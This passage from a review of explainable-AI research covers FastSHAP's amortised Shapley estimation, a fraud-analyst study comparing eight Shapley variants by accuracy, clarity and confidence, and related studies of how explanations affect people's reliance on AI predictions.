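Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore used amortisation, which means doing most of the computation once, in advance. They trained a neural network that takes a case and outputs the scores of all its features in a single pass. This approach comes from *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021).

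The obvious way to train such a network would be to compute Shapley values for thousands of cases and have the network imitate them, but computing them would take too long. FastSHAP trains the network without them, by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a random case $x$ and a random subset $S$ of its features. Subsets with a high weight in KernelSHAP come up more often.
2. Have the network predict a score for every feature.
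3. Check whether the scores add up to the total change in the model's output. If they don't, divide the difference equally among the features.
4. Add up the scores of the features in $S$, compare the sum with how much the output changes when only those features are known, and adjust the network to reduce the error.

The network is therefore minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

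where $\hat\phi_i(x)$ is the network's score for feature $i$ and $v_x(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known.

For the fraud alert with the mean baseline, suppose the network predicts 0.25 for the device, 0.24 for the address and 0.05 for the amount. These add up to 0.54 instead of 0.60, so step 3 adds 0.02 to each, giving 0.27, 0.26 and 0.07. If $S$ contains the device and the address, their scores add up to 0.53, but knowing only those two features raises the output by 0.50, so the error is 0.03. No set of scores fits every subset of this payment's features. The Shapley values are the best compromise, as in KernelSHAP's regression. Jethani and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network with enough data would learn them exactly.

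On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP had to run the model 1,200 to 2,000 times per case to match the accuracy of one pass through the FastSHAP network. On one collection of photographs, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 18 hours. Training the FastSHAP network took almost two and a half hours, so FastSHAP would save time after about 135 images. It also worked with three different ways of filling in absent features. Its main disadvantage in a live system is that engineers need to retrain the network whenever they change the model it explains.

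Amortisation also made the comparison fairer, because all eight versions used the same method and were equally fast. To check the networks' accuracy, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the networks' scores with those from KernelSHAP runs with many samples. The network and KernelSHAP ranked the same feature first in 90% of cases for the zero baseline and filtered conditional versions, and in 80% to 86% for the mean baseline, uniform, marginal and joint-marginal versions. They agreed in only 63% of cases for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version.

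The researchers concluded that differences between versions came from the definitions rather than from errors in the approximation. That is reasonable for most of the versions, but participants who saw a counterfactual explanation often saw the wrong feature ranked first. The results for the conditional and counterfactual versions may therefore partly reflect the network's errors.

### How participants reviewed the cases

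The cases came from five datasets. One contained real card payments, and the others concerned home-equity loans, consumer credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. Participants always saw the model's risk score and could look at the data. In every condition except the control, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest scores, along with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high".

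Participants decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. They did not know which version they were seeing. The statistical analysis combined all five datasets and adjusted for case difficulty and each participant's experience.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and a probability of 80% gives odds of 4. An odds ratio compares the odds in two conditions:

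$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means that a version was no different from the average explanation. If people found the average explanation clear half of the time, they would find a version with an odds ratio of 1.52 clear 60% of the time, and one with an odds ratio of 0.57 clear 36% of the time.

| Version | Correct decision | Clear explanation | Higher confidence |
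|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The columns for correct decisions and confidence compare each version with a baseline of no explanation. The clarity column compares each version with the average of all the versions, because without an explanation participants had nothing to rate for clarity.

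No version had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Joint-marginal explanations were clearer than average, while the zero baseline, uniform and filtered conditional versions were less clear. The zero baseline and uniform versions also slowed a typical review by 16% and 11%, respectively.

Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean baseline versions. Participants often found the filtered conditional version confusing, yet their confidence also rose with it. That increase only just reached significance, and about one of the 24 comparisons in the table would look significant by chance.

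### What the accuracy results can rule out

Explanations may still have affected accuracy. The standard error for the conditional version implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be from 73% to 85%. A drop or rise of that size would matter to a fraud team.

The experiment also can't show whether professional analysts respond differently. It included only five, so even a large difference between them and the other participants could be hard to detect. Many of the other participants knew machine learning and Shapley values well, so they may have read the charts better than most fraud analysts would.

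### Quality measures that need no people

Researchers usually judge explanation methods with measures they can calculate without human participants. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated these five:

- Deletion removes features from the most to the least important and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain.
- Insertion puts the features back in the same order and measures how quickly the model becomes certain again.
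- Sensitivity is how much the scores change after a small change to the input, relative to the change in the model's output.
- Contrastivity is how much the scores differ between a case and an altered copy on the other side of the decision threshold.
- Sparsity is how far the scores are concentrated in a few features.

To measure sparsity, they divided the sum of the scores' sizes by the square root of the sum of their squares:

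$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}}$$

A low ratio means a sparse explanation. For the fraud alert, the ratio is 1.16 with the zero baseline, where the foreign address gets most of the credit, and 1.57 with the mean baseline.

The zero baseline did best on deletion, the uniform version on sensitivity, and the filtered conditional version on insertion, contrastivity and sparsity. An engineer who chose by any of these measures would have picked one of the three versions that participants found less clear than average.

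The researchers then tested whether the measures for each explanation predicted how clear participants found it or how confident they were. None of the standard measures was positively linked to either. Sparser explanations went with lower confidence, although designers often assume that a short list of reasons is easier to understand. One possible reason is that when one feature gets nearly all the credit, the other three bars in the chart almost disappear and the reader sees less evidence.

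Lower confidence is not necessarily a fault. If explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate, a measure that predicts confidence would be a poor guide to an explanation's quality. This analysis did not test whether the measures predict better decisions.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between faithfulness and understanding more directly. The researchers showed 200 people line graphs with highlighting meant to mark the part that a simulated AI had used to sort each graph into one of two classes. The highlighting overlapped the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

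| Correctness of the highlighting | AI's answers predicted correctly | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness mattered, but once the highlighting was only 70% correct, making it worse had little further effect. The people with the least accurate highlighting did little better than guessing as a group, yet more than a third of them still thought they understood the AI.

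Baer and colleagues also used a method that would have helped with the accuracy results in the fraud study. They decided beforehand that a drop of 10 percentage points would matter, then tested whether the data ruled out a drop that large. The data ruled it out for the step from 70% to 55% correctness. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, which is more informative than "not significant".

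Another approach is to train a program on human judgements. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* introduces a score that predicts which explanations of images people will prefer. This could help with choosing a display, but preferences can be misleading, as confidence can. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection* (Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi, 2026), software experts generally preferred LIME to SHAP because it was clearer and easier to use, but this does not show that LIME would help them make better decisions.

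### Confidence and reliance on wrong predictions

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that greater confidence without greater accuracy creates a severe risk of automation bias. The concern is plausible, but they did not report how often participants agreed with the model when it was wrong. People can become more confident without changing their decisions, and some extra confidence would be appropriate if participants had been less confident than their accuracy justified.

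Participants' accuracy fell steeply when the model's score was far from the truth, while their confidence fell much less. The participants may have followed wrong scores, or the same cases may have led both people and models to wrong answers. This estimate combines reviews with and without explanations, so it does not show whether the explanations made the problem worse.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance directly by asking 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. When it disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds of switching to its answer were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart of feature scores as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with the same scores in text. Both estimates are very uncertain, with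 confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 21 and 2 to 22. The bar charts and text were also tested in a later round with a different AI, which could account for part of the difference.

Across all conditions, participants switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. People with no experience of AI who read the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but barely helped them tell good advice from bad.

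Many participants may not have read the explanations closely. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so participants had little reason to read on. They generally spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them.

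*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which explanations again raised confidence but not accuracy. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. Relying more on an AI is therefore not always harmful.

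### Experiments that found a benefit

An explanation is more likely to improve decisions if it points to useful information that people would otherwise miss. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applied this idea to an explanation for people estimating house prices. The study first collected other people's estimates, then worked out which features gave the model information that those estimates lacked and highlighted them in the SHAP table.

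Participants estimated each price, saw the model's prediction and estimated again. Their average error fell by 5.96 percentage points with no explanation, 5.88 with SHAP, and 6.94 with both SHAP and the highlights. SHAP alone therefore didn't reduce the error any further than the prediction did, but adding the highlights reduced it by about one more point.

The experiment's design favoured this result. The model used two features labelled only "X" and "Y", which participants could not interpret, so it had information they lacked. With a model that used only the four features participants understood, the highlights came with a smaller reduction, of 5.31 points. The method also requires a record of decisions people made without the AI's help, which a fraud team would not have if its analysts always saw the risk score.

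*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two earlier studies. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when they were detecting deceptive texts. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations gave them little useful information they did not already have, and their decisions hardly improved.

The type of explanation may matter too. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Participants' accuracy improved with counterfactual explanations, which show a change that would have reversed the AI's prediction, but not with feature-based ones. This was true even though participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand. Counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was right, because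 people followed its correct predictions more often.

Examples of similar cases have also helped people more than feature scores have. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with census data in which people predicted incomes. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came with similar past cases, less accurate with no AI advice, and least accurate when the advice came with feature scores. The fraud analysts had asked Amarasinghe and colleagues for similar information about past decisions.
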